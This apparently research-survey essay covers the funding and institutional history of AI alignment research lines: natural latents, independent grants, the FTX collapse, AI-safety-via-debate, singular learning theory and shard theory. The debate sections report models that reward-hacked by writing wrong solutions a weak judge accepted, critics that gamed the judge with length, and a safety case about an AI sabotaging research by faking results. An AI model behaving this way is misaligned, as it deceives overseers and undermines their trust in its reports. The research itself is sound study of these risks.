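John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds, learning about the same world, come to use much the same concepts. If that holds for people and AI systems, an AI probably has some internal counterpart to what people mean by "temperature", and researchers could try to find it. There is some evidence for the hypothesis. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind, and different neural networks seem to form similar representations. But two models can make identical predictions using quite different concepts, so Wentworth looked for conditions that guarantee a translation between them. This was not an obvious line of research for an employer to fund. In a 2022 interview on AXRP, Wentworth discussed topics including how bacteria find sugar and whether financial markets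 are agents.

The main result concerns *natural latents*. A latent is something that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws green and purple lines, copies the picture without the purple ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures. Anyone can read them off either picture, and once someone knows them, Alice's picture is no further help in predicting Bob's. In symbols, $\Lambda$ is a natural latent of $X_1$ and $X_2$ if

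$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $\Lambda$.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that these conditions guarantee a translation. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about the two pictures, and the person thinks in terms of green lines. The AI may use any concept that fully accounts for what the pictures have in common. The green lines are in both pictures, so the AI's concept must contain enough information to work them out.

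They also proved the converse, that a concept the person can be sure of translating must be readable from each picture alone. This is because the AI might take the whole of Alice's picture as its concept, or the whole of Bob's, and either would account for the overlap.

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only roughly. Earlier versions of the theory did not handle this well, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves on average about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

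The guarantee holds only if both parties make the same predictions and divide the world into parts in the same way, and some sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorems also don't show whether the concepts that matter most for alignment, such as what a person values, are natural latents.

Several people have taken up the hypothesis. Lang, Jenner and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, restated Wentworth's claims, wrote out formal proofs of several results, and criticised the agenda's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Lang then wrote a paper with Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others on cause and effect at different levels of abstraction. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists that paper and Eisenstat's theory of concepts, and estimates that one to ten full-time people work on the agenda. It also lists work on why neural networks converge that doesn't use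 Wentworth's mathematics, so the entry makes the follow-on work look larger than it is.

Research on the general question would probably continue if Wentworth stopped, because Eisenstat and others have their own approaches to it. Work on natural latents is more at risk, because Wentworth and David Lorell have written most of the theory, with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, by a newcomer, was still filling in gaps in their explanations.

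### Richard Möhn's four years

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020) describes Richard Möhn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, Japan, far from any centre of alignment research. Paul Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without income. When the money ended, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund, and both turned him down.

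By his account, he needed results and contacts to get funding, but without funding he did not have time to get either. A single job application could take a week away from research. The AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, accepted him for 2020 and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not raise enough money to live on for the three months.

Möhn blames only himself. He thinks his biggest mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, when he should have first spent about two years on the basics of machine learning. He also changed subjects several times and had to start from scratch each time. He wrote that a patient mentor with time for a weekly call would have helped, but he didn't know how to find one.

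Möhn drifted between several problems because nobody was responsible for telling him to pick one, whereas Kosoy used the same freedom to stay with one problem for years. A doctoral programme would have given Möhn a supervisor and time to study. His account is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to start a research line on grants than of how long an established one lasts.

### The FTX Future Fund

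For most of 2022, it looked as if alignment research would no longer be short of money. The FTX Future Fund launched that February, mainly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion a year on improving the long-term future, including AI alignment. In its first four months it made 262 grants worth $132 million, about $32 million of it for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. The AI safety grants alone came to nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

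FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The whole team at its Future Fund resigned, saying they believed the fund could not honour its grants. About $160 million in promised grants never reached the recipients.

Grantees who had already received their money could also lose it. The Future Fund had given ALTER $320,000, and ALTER was using FTX money to pay for work on Kosoy's agenda. ALTER reported at the end of 2023 that, under a settlement with the FTX debtors, it had returned everything it had not spent or committed before the bankruptcy, about two thirds of the grant. After the collapse, it also had banking problems and difficulty receiving other grants.

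No single funder replaced the Future Fund. Scene Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* preserves a passage about readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten offering money, but they could hardly make up several hundred million dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants within weeks. A donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one chosen at random decides where it goes, promised to pay for a researcher to work on Kosoy's agenda. Lightspeed Grants then contributed $316,900 for learning theory. Kosoy published her overview of the agenda five months after the bankruptcy, so the collapse delayed the hiring more than the research. If she had relied on one funder, she might well have had to stop.

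### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was the usual place for an individual to apply. Its average grant was about $42,000, and Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* gives a median of $25,000, about a tenth of the median at Coefficient Giving. At Möhn's $5,000 a month, $25,000 lasts five months. Some stipends lasted longer. Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 in July 2022 for nine months of independent research alongside a doctorate, according to ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He later founded Apollo Research.

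The fund was repeatedly short of money. In 2023 it granted $6.67 million and accepted about 19% of applications. It published its list of borderline applications partly to show donors what a little more money would pay for.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in 2026, but not for lack of money. *Closing the LTFF*, by Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explains that its managers decided to step back at a time when other funders were asking how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. Most of the managers had made grants part-time alongside other work, which now seemed more valuable to them. Parikh also found that many of the most exciting grants were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund, as grants to individuals could be. Over time, this affected which applications Parikh was willing to consider. Even a grantee with no employer can therefore depend on what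 a charity's administrators find manageable.

EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team and about $1 million, enough for roughly two dozen grants of its predecessor's average size. It accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically gives less than $150,000. But it is meant for early-stage projects and expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, so it would suit someone in Möhn's position in 2019 better than a theorist in the eighth year of a research agenda.

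The old fund's former managers will distribute up to three quarters of its remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors rely on shared evaluators. The organisers expect to give away $15–25 million in the first round, at least twice what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in 2023, and individuals are eligible. Where applicants agreed, the organisers imported nearly all the old fund's applications. Independent researchers may therefore have more money available to them than before, but they have to persuade a new set of people to fund them.

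### Why these failures are hard to see

The end of Superalignment made the news, and the Future of Humanity Institute left a long final report. A researcher whose stipend runs out usually takes a job without any public notice. Möhn's four years are on record because he chose to write about them.

The annual agenda reviews are little help because they mostly miss exploratory work. A person who spends a year on an idea and drops it before publishing never appears in the list of live agendas, so they can't later be moved to the Graveyard. Grant records show when money was awarded but seldom when the work ended, and sometimes they omit the award too. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant recalls that the organisers' spreadsheets left out a follow-up grant until the participant told them about it.

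Independent researchers have no post to leave, so it is also hard to define when they have stopped. Hobbhahn's stipend ended because he moved on to something bigger. One person who replied to Möhn had given up on alignment research around 2004 or 2005 and returned to it in 2017, unpaid and in their spare time. Another guessed that most people in Möhn's position would quit after a few years if they didn't get better support, but called this a wild guess, having only just begun interviewing people at the start of such careers.

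Kosoy and Wentworth show that a line of research can run for years on grants, but they are well known partly because they lasted, so their examples can't tell us how often that happens. Finding out would require tracing the recipients of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants, including those who published nothing, and asking what they did when the money ended.

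## The case that people, not employers, carry the work

Kosoy and Wentworth kept their ideas going through one funder after another. Research in universities, nonprofits and companies may likewise continue for as long as a few people stay committed to it. On this view, employers matter mainly because they affect what researchers can take with them when they leave. Researchers can easily take definitions, proofs and published methods to a new job, but they usually have to leave behind unpublished results, internal software and access to a company's models.

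If researchers, rather than their employers, keep a line of research going, it should survive when they change jobs and fade at the employer they left. It should also end when they lose interest, even if there is still money for it. Olah's work on circuits, which moved from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, fits the first prediction. Research on debate between AI systems has passed through four organisations since 2018 and allows a fuller test.

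### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. The method, like OpenAI's later weak-to-strong research, is meant for AI systems whose work people can't reliably judge on their own. Two AI systems take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won.

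Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports but can now weigh the point. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The theoretical motivation comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Replace the human judge with a fast program $H$, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, $H$ can solve the class of problems called P. If one AI gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can also settle the problems in NP, such as whether a very large Sudoku has a solution. If two AIs argue opposite sides of a question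 $q$, Alice can win whenever

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

This means Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has a further answer ($x_2$), and so on until the judge's check comes out in her favour. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

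Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Alice states how many primes there are below one billion, and Bob thinks her count is wrong. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 30 steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test whether one number is prime.

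Irving and colleagues tried a very simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. One player then argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, taking turns to choose which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. The experiment showed that the game could favour honesty, but the players could reveal only genuine pixels, while people in an ordinary argument can make false statements.

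### From OpenAI to Resolution

All three inventors of AI safety via debate later left OpenAI. Irving went to DeepMind, and for a time Christiano continued the work at OpenAI with Beth Barnes. Their *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) added cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent that doesn't know what has been said since. A dishonest debater then has to keep its story consistent, and in theory debate can settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

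In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano also found a serious difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but lose because they can't find the false step. After Barnes and Christiano left, OpenAI's closest work was on related methods, such as training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

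Irving found new collaborators at Google DeepMind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed another weakness of the 2018 theory, which assumed that the honest debater could do unlimited computation. In their new protocols, if a problem takes $T$ steps to solve, the honest debater needs only on the order of $T \log T$ steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the task grows. If an AI drafts a contract, for example, a person has to read only a set number of its sentences, however long the contract is. The three also extended the results to human judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question, and checked the main theorem for that case with proof-checking software.

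To gain this efficiency, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could in principle check line by line. An AI that writes software would have to explain how every piece of the code works, and could no longer go straight to the disputed part.

After Irving left DeepMind for Britain's AI Security Institute at the end of 2023, research on debate continued in both places. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025), written at the British institute, sets out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. Developers would have to show that the AI had become good at debate, that this made it mostly honest, that it would stay honest once in use, and that its users could tolerate some errors. No debate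 protocol can establish all of this alone, so the paper lists open problems for researchers.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues then returned to the problem that Barnes and Christiano had found. In an invented example, Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, Bob has to choose a subclaim to attack and would find the false one only one time in 100. Under the new rules, Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*, who only has to give each subclaim a probability, say 99%. Alice must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. Since she doesn't know where the error is either, she gains nothing on average from these challenges. If the subclaims are independent, Bob's probabilities imply only a 37% chance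 that the whole argument is sound ($0.99^{100}$), so it fails.

A correct argument that needs all 100 subclaims could fail in the same way. Each of Bob's estimates would be wrong by only one percentage point, too little for Alice to gain much by challenging it, but the errors add up. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. Even without stability, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation.

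The first version of this paper had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen at Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin, found it, corrected the definition of stability and became co-authors. The July 2026 version lists Irving at Resolution, though he did the work at the British institute, and lists two other authors at Google DeepMind. Three of Irving's employers had therefore supported parts of one collaboration.

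Irving moved to Resolution partly because the family was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. Jacob Pfau took a similar path. The 2023 agenda review lists Pfau in a group at New York University and Anthropic that worked on debate, and Pfau later joined the British institute and co-founded Resolution.

Debate research also continued at Google DeepMind without Irving. The 2023 review lists only Irving for the company's work in this area, while the 2024 review lists Rohin Shah, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras instead. More than two years after Irving left, the DeepMind group published one of the most important experiments on debate. The research therefore did not depend on one person. It faded at OpenAI, where the people who cared most about it left, but enough such people stayed at DeepMind to continue it.

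### What the experiments found

In early experiments, people answered questions about long stories after reading one or two turns of debate, which did not significantly improve their accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates between people who could see a story that the judge could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in those consultancies came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence.

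Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not see. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker models acting as judges. But part of the gain came from quotations from the story, which the debaters could show to the judge. When Google DeepMind tested debate later that year on tasks where debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. This is a problem for the method's main purpose, because a superhuman AI would differ from its judge in ability as well as in what it could see.

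All these experiments used debate to help judges, but the original proposal was to use it for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without debate, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is a form of *reward hacking*. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the same model also played a critic that tried to show each solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not fall after its peak.

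Debate's peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the steadier accuracy matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The method also needed a strict word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

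People who had no part in the original work now test debate too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at universities and research institutes in Argentina and Europe. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific development, read a debate between two copies of a strong model, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy instead of debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

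This is a modest success, since guessing would give 50% and the people who read debates started with lower accuracy, which left them more room to improve. When small groups of people voted after a debate, with confident members' votes counting more, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

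Others are extending or criticising the theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about how much work debate requires of the human judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters can use their statements to reveal information they should not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether hearing a critic helps a weak judge give better training labels. This follow-on work is substantial, but after eight years nobody has shown that debate works for judging systems far more capable than people. The founders' persistence explains much of debate's history, but the research could probably continue without them now.

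### Singular learning theory

The other main research line at Resolution moved from a university to a nonprofit. *Singular learning theory*, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, studies models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind. For each type of solution a network might learn, the theory defines a *learning coefficient* $\lambda$, which is lower when more nearby settings work about equally well. With $n$ training examples and an average error of $L$, the theory predicts that Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

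$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n.$$

Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.100 and a coefficient of 10, while a more complex one has an error of 0.099 and a coefficient of 50. The simple solution has the lower total until there are about 530,000 examples, after which the complex one does. Researchers call such a change a *phase transition*. If dangerous abilities or goals also form suddenly like this, developers might be able to detect them as they appear during training.

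Daniel Murfet worked on the theory as a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus*, by van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, introduced a small nonprofit to apply the theory to alignment, with Murfet as research director. The nonprofit had a $142,000 grant and a fiscal sponsor, and its collaborators included five doctoral students at Melbourne. The founders acknowledged that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in neural networks, or whether they would be useful for alignment.

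Murfet kept the Melbourne post at first and later left it to work at Timaeus. When Timaeus's leaders helped found Resolution in 2026, the research moved again without stopping. The founders also have a scientific reason for combining learning theory with debate. Debate theory describes how two ideal players would behave, but ordinary training might never produce such players. Learning theory could help predict what training will produce.

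This history supports the view that research follows people, since Murfet and the founders of Timaeus have stayed with the subject through two changes of institution. But Murfet's first employer still mattered, because a tenured salary let Murfet help start Timaeus when its only grant would have paid a few people for a year. Watanabe's theory would continue as a branch of mathematics even if everyone at Resolution stopped using it, so only its application to alignment depends on this group.

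### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope began developing *shard theory* in 2022, and their later work shows how a line of research can end while its researchers remain active. They argued that an AI trained with rewards does not necessarily adopt reward as its goal. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, so it may produce several influences on behaviour, or *shards*, each active in particular situations. People may acquire values in a similar way. If so, developers wouldn't need to specify a perfect goal, as long as some of the AI's strongest shards led it to care about people.

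Turner and colleagues looked for shards in a network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if it had acquired two goals. They also found a pattern in the network's activations that corresponded to the presence of cheese. When they subtracted this pattern, the network largely ignored the cheese. They later used similar methods to change what language models wrote.

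This technique, called *activation steering*, soon drew more interest than the theory behind it. The 2023 agenda review lists Turner and Pope under shard theory but praises their experiments on controlling and interpreting models. The next year's entry was titled "(Descendents of) shard theory", described the work as mostly experimental machine learning, and named four new people alongside Turner and Pope. One of the newer projects was *gradient routing*, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data and can be studied without any knowledge of shard theory.

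Turner had moved from academic research to Google DeepMind by then, but there is no sign that an employer ordered the shift from theory to experiments. The experiments were probably more productive. Work on shard theory's original question lasted only a few years. The theory's methods have lasted longer, and many groups that never accepted the theory now use activation steering.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, has described a similar tendency across the field. In a passage quoted in the 2025 review, he recalls research partners starting with a common project and then "slowly drifting apart" as their tastes diverged. If a line of research depends on a few committed people and they become interested in something else, nobody has the job of finishing it. An institution might correct that weakness.

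### The lists of inactive agendas

The annual reviews show where some other lines of research ended. The table classifies the entries in their Graveyards and in their lists of agendas or organisations with no public output in the year reviewed. The 2024 counts are minimums.

| List | University | Nonprofit | Company | Independent grant | None or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graveyard, 2024 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
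| No public output, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Graveyard, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No public output, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The three university entries are the Future of Humanity Institute, David Krueger's former group at Cambridge, and the Prague-based Alignment of Complex Systems group's project on interactions between language models. The nonprofit entry is MIRI's agent foundations team. The companies' entries in the 2024 Graveyard are OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. In 2025 the compilers added about half of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, much of whose work was not about alignment. They also added "Science of Evals", which called for more rigorous testing of AI models and never belonged to a single organisation.

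Companies account for seven of the thirteen entries, but this doesn't mean that their research ends more often. The lists don't include how many lines of research began in each setting, and companies give their teams names that outsiders notice. No independent grantee appears, which reflects how easily their projects can end unnoticed.

The lists are more informative about what happened to the people. Members of the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI's team and Superalignment all continued related work elsewhere. The 2024 Graveyard lists fourteen researchers and executives who had left under OpenAI's entry, as if their departure itself ended an agenda. Most of the 2024 entries record the closure of an organization or team whose members continued their research.

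Krueger's group shows how incomplete such a move can be. The 2024 review lists the Cambridge group as inactive and Krueger's new group in Montreal as active. In 2023 the Cambridge group had about twelve people, and the review named Krueger, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Lauro Langosco. The Montreal entry gives an estimate of one to ten people and names Krueger with two different colleagues. Krueger's research interests moved to Canada, but the Cambridge students' knowledge of unfinished projects may not have.

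The Prague group, by contrast, dropped its project on language models, even though the project's researchers and their employer both remained. It kept working on its theory of how smaller agents combine into larger ones.

### Ten lines over three years

The next table tracks ten lines of research that the 2023 review listed with a named researcher or group. The 2025 entries also draw on work these groups published that year.

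| Research line | Home in 2023 | Home in 2024 | Home in 2025 | Active in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Google DeepMind; New York University with Anthropic | Google DeepMind; Anthropic | Google DeepMind; UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Singular learning theory | University of Melbourne; Timaeus | Timaeus | Timaeus | Yes |
| Shard theory | No single home | Grants and training programmes | No single home | Only as different work |
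| Learning-theoretic agenda | Grants, including from MIRI | Grants | CORAL | Yes |
| Natural abstractions | Grants | Grants | Grants | Yes |
| Heuristic arguments | ARC | ARC | ARC | Yes |
| Assistance games | CHAI, Berkeley | Berkeley and other universities | Berkeley and other universities | Yes |
| Human social instincts | Astera Institute, a nonprofit | Astera Institute | Astera Institute | Yes |
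| Checking a model's written reasoning | Anthropic | Anthropic, no public output | Several companies | Yes, under other names |
| Cognitive emulation | Conjecture, a company | Conjecture | Conjecture | No public output |

Eight of the ten lines of research were still active in a recognisable form after two years. That is a short time, and a line that already had a name and a leader in 2023 had survived its riskiest period. According to the introduction to the 2023 review, however, the live agendas had changed completely in the previous five years.

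For most of these lines, the table can't separate the person's effect from the employer's. Byrnes, for example, has studied human social instincts throughout, and Astera has always paid for it. It would be easier to tell which mattered more if Byrnes had moved or Astera had hired someone else to study the same subject.

Three of the research lines provide better evidence. ARC and Berkeley each kept a line going despite large changes in staff, although a leader who believed in the idea was always involved. The third line is Anthropic's research on "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant training models to write out their real reasoning so that people could check it. This research produced nothing public under that name in 2024, but by 2025 several companies were studying how to monitor models' written reasoning, because newer models routinely reasoned in writing. Once the idea was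 widely useful, it no longer depended on its first employer or its first researchers.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Alignment has too few lines of research to show how much a leading researcher matters, and researchers don't change jobs at random, since they may leave because a line is already failing. The economist Pierre Azoulay and co-authors avoided this problem in the life sciences by studying eminent scientists who died while still active. An early death usually has nothing to do with how well a scientist's field is doing, so what happens to the field afterwards is better evidence of the scientist's influence.

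*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the co-authors of 112 leading scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. It compared each co-author's publications before and after the death with those of similar scientists whose eminent collaborators were still alive. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close a co-author's subject was to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

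The last finding supports the view that shared ideas matter more than a shared employer. But the average decline was small, and it covers everything the co-authors published. They could have kept up most of their output by moving to other subjects, in which case the dead scientist's own line of research would have declined much more than their total output did.

The later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), measured this directly by following the small fields around 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. It identified each field from papers on closely related subjects and compared it with fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The additional papers built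 on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from newcomers, who seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader during the leader's lifetime. Fewer newcomers arrived where the dead scientist's close collaborators still had a strong hold on the field.

In the life sciences, a particular approach seems to depend on a leading researcher, and their colleagues don't fully replace them. Other researchers take up the problem, often in a new direction. By the definition used here, that can count as the end of one research line and the start of another, though it may be an improvement for the science.

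The comparison with alignment is weaker for two reasons. A life science field can draw newcomers from thousands of laboratories, but if Kosoy and Appel stopped working on infra-Bayesianism, only a handful of people could take it up quickly. A researcher who changes jobs, unlike one who dies, can also still answer questions and write papers with former colleagues, as Irving did with the DeepMind group and Christiano did with ARC. These studies therefore probably exaggerate how much a line of research loses when its leader only changes employer.

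## How the length and source of funding affect survival

Daniel Murfet could help start Timaeus because the University of Melbourne was still paying a salary. Any steady income might have done as well. If most lines of research end because the money runs out, a long grant should protect one as well as tenure does, and funders could write longer grants without worrying about where the recipient works. But tenure also gives a professor control over the choice of subject and a supply of students, and a grant may provide neither.

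### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a researcher relies on one-year grants, each with an 80% chance of renewal. Five years of work would require four renewals, so the chance of being funded for all five years is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. A single five-year grant needs no renewals in that time. The 80% figure is invented for illustration.

A second funder helps a great deal if either one could pay for the whole line of research and each decides independently. If each refuses 20% of the time, both refuse in the same year only 4% of the time. The benefit is smaller if a funder who has refused once never funds the work again, or if the funders follow one another, perhaps because they consult the same advisers or because the small one waits to see what the large one does. If the second funder copies the first half the time and otherwise decides independently, both refuse 12% of the time.

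Funders can also lose their money at the same time. Chen asked people who know AI safety funding how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them relayed an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, equivalent to about 5% a year, but would have guessed higher.

| How the line gets its money | Calculation | Chance of funding for all five years |
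|---|---|---|
| One funder, yearly grants | $0.8^4$ | 41% |
| One funder, two-year grants | $0.8^2$ | 64% |
| One funder, a single five-year grant | no renewals | 100% |
| Two independent funders, yearly grants | $(1-0.2^2)^4$ | 85% |
| The same, but a funder who refuses never returns | $1-(1-0.8^4)^2$ | 65% |
| Two funders, one copying the other half the time | $(1-0.12)^4$ | 60% |
| Two independent funders, both ruined by a crash | $(0.95 \times 0.96)^4$ | 69% |

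If one funder always copies the other, the chance falls back to 41%. If every funder would lose its money in the same crash, adding more funders can't raise the chance above 81% ($0.95^4$).

Long grants make existing lines of research more secure but leave people with new ideas waiting longer, which the table doesn't show. With yearly grants and 80% renewal, a fund that can support ten lines at a time drops two a year on average and starts two new ones. With five-year grants and the same renewal rate, only two lines a year come up for a decision, so the fund has room for a new one about every two and a half years. A funder might also judge a five-year grant more strictly when it ends. If it renewed only a third of them, a line would have about the same chance of reaching its sixth year as on yearly grants ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), though the researcher would have had five uninterrupted years.

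### When a grant lapses

The calculation counts a line of research as ended once its money stops, but some lines survive a gap in funding. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has had at least eight funders and continued after one of them, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed.

The best evidence on funding gaps comes from American biomedicine. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied the R01, the standard laboratory grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually lasts four or five years. They looked only at grants that NIH renewed. In about a fifth of these between 2005 and 2018, the new money arrived at least 30 days after the old grant ended, for example because Congress passed the budget late. The researchers linked university payroll data to tax records and compared staff who went through a gap with similar staff who did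 not.

The study's main sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01. Among those with continuous funding, the share without a job in the United States rose from about 4% shortly before the grant expired to 12% five years after. A gap in funding added another 3 percentage points. It added 6 points for doctoral students and postdocs and had no detectable effect for faculty. About half of the additional people without US jobs had left the country, and most were publishing less or not at all. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had started another job by the time the money came.

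Laboratories lose people when funding lapses because salaries are their main expense. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that laboratories whose funding was interrupted cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the gap to a year after it, and by more than 90% in the worst month. Most of the cut came from payments to employees.

In laboratories with more than one R01, by contrast, a funding gap had no measurable effect on employment. All of those grants came from NIH, so a second grant can protect a team even when it comes from the same funder, as long as the two don't expire together. A second grant from the same funder would help much less if that funder lost interest in the subject. Laboratories with several grants were also about twice as large, so they may have coped better for other reasons.

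These results support part of the case for universities. A professor still has a salary during a funding gap and still knows what the next project should be, but the people who would have carried it out may have left. An independent grantee has no salary to rely on. Since NIH renewed every grant in the study, a permanent loss of funding presumably does more damage than Tham and colleagues measured. They also tracked people rather than lines of research, so the number of projects that ended is unknown.

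### Whether longer grants change the research

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) examines long-term funding by comparing two groups of accomplished life scientists. The first group was 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The second was 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed NIH grants to run their laboratories.

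A Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointment typically lasts five years, and the first review is lenient. If the institute ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. It funds the scientist, who may change projects at will. NIH pays for a specified project, usually for three to five years, and its reviewers are less forgiving of failure.

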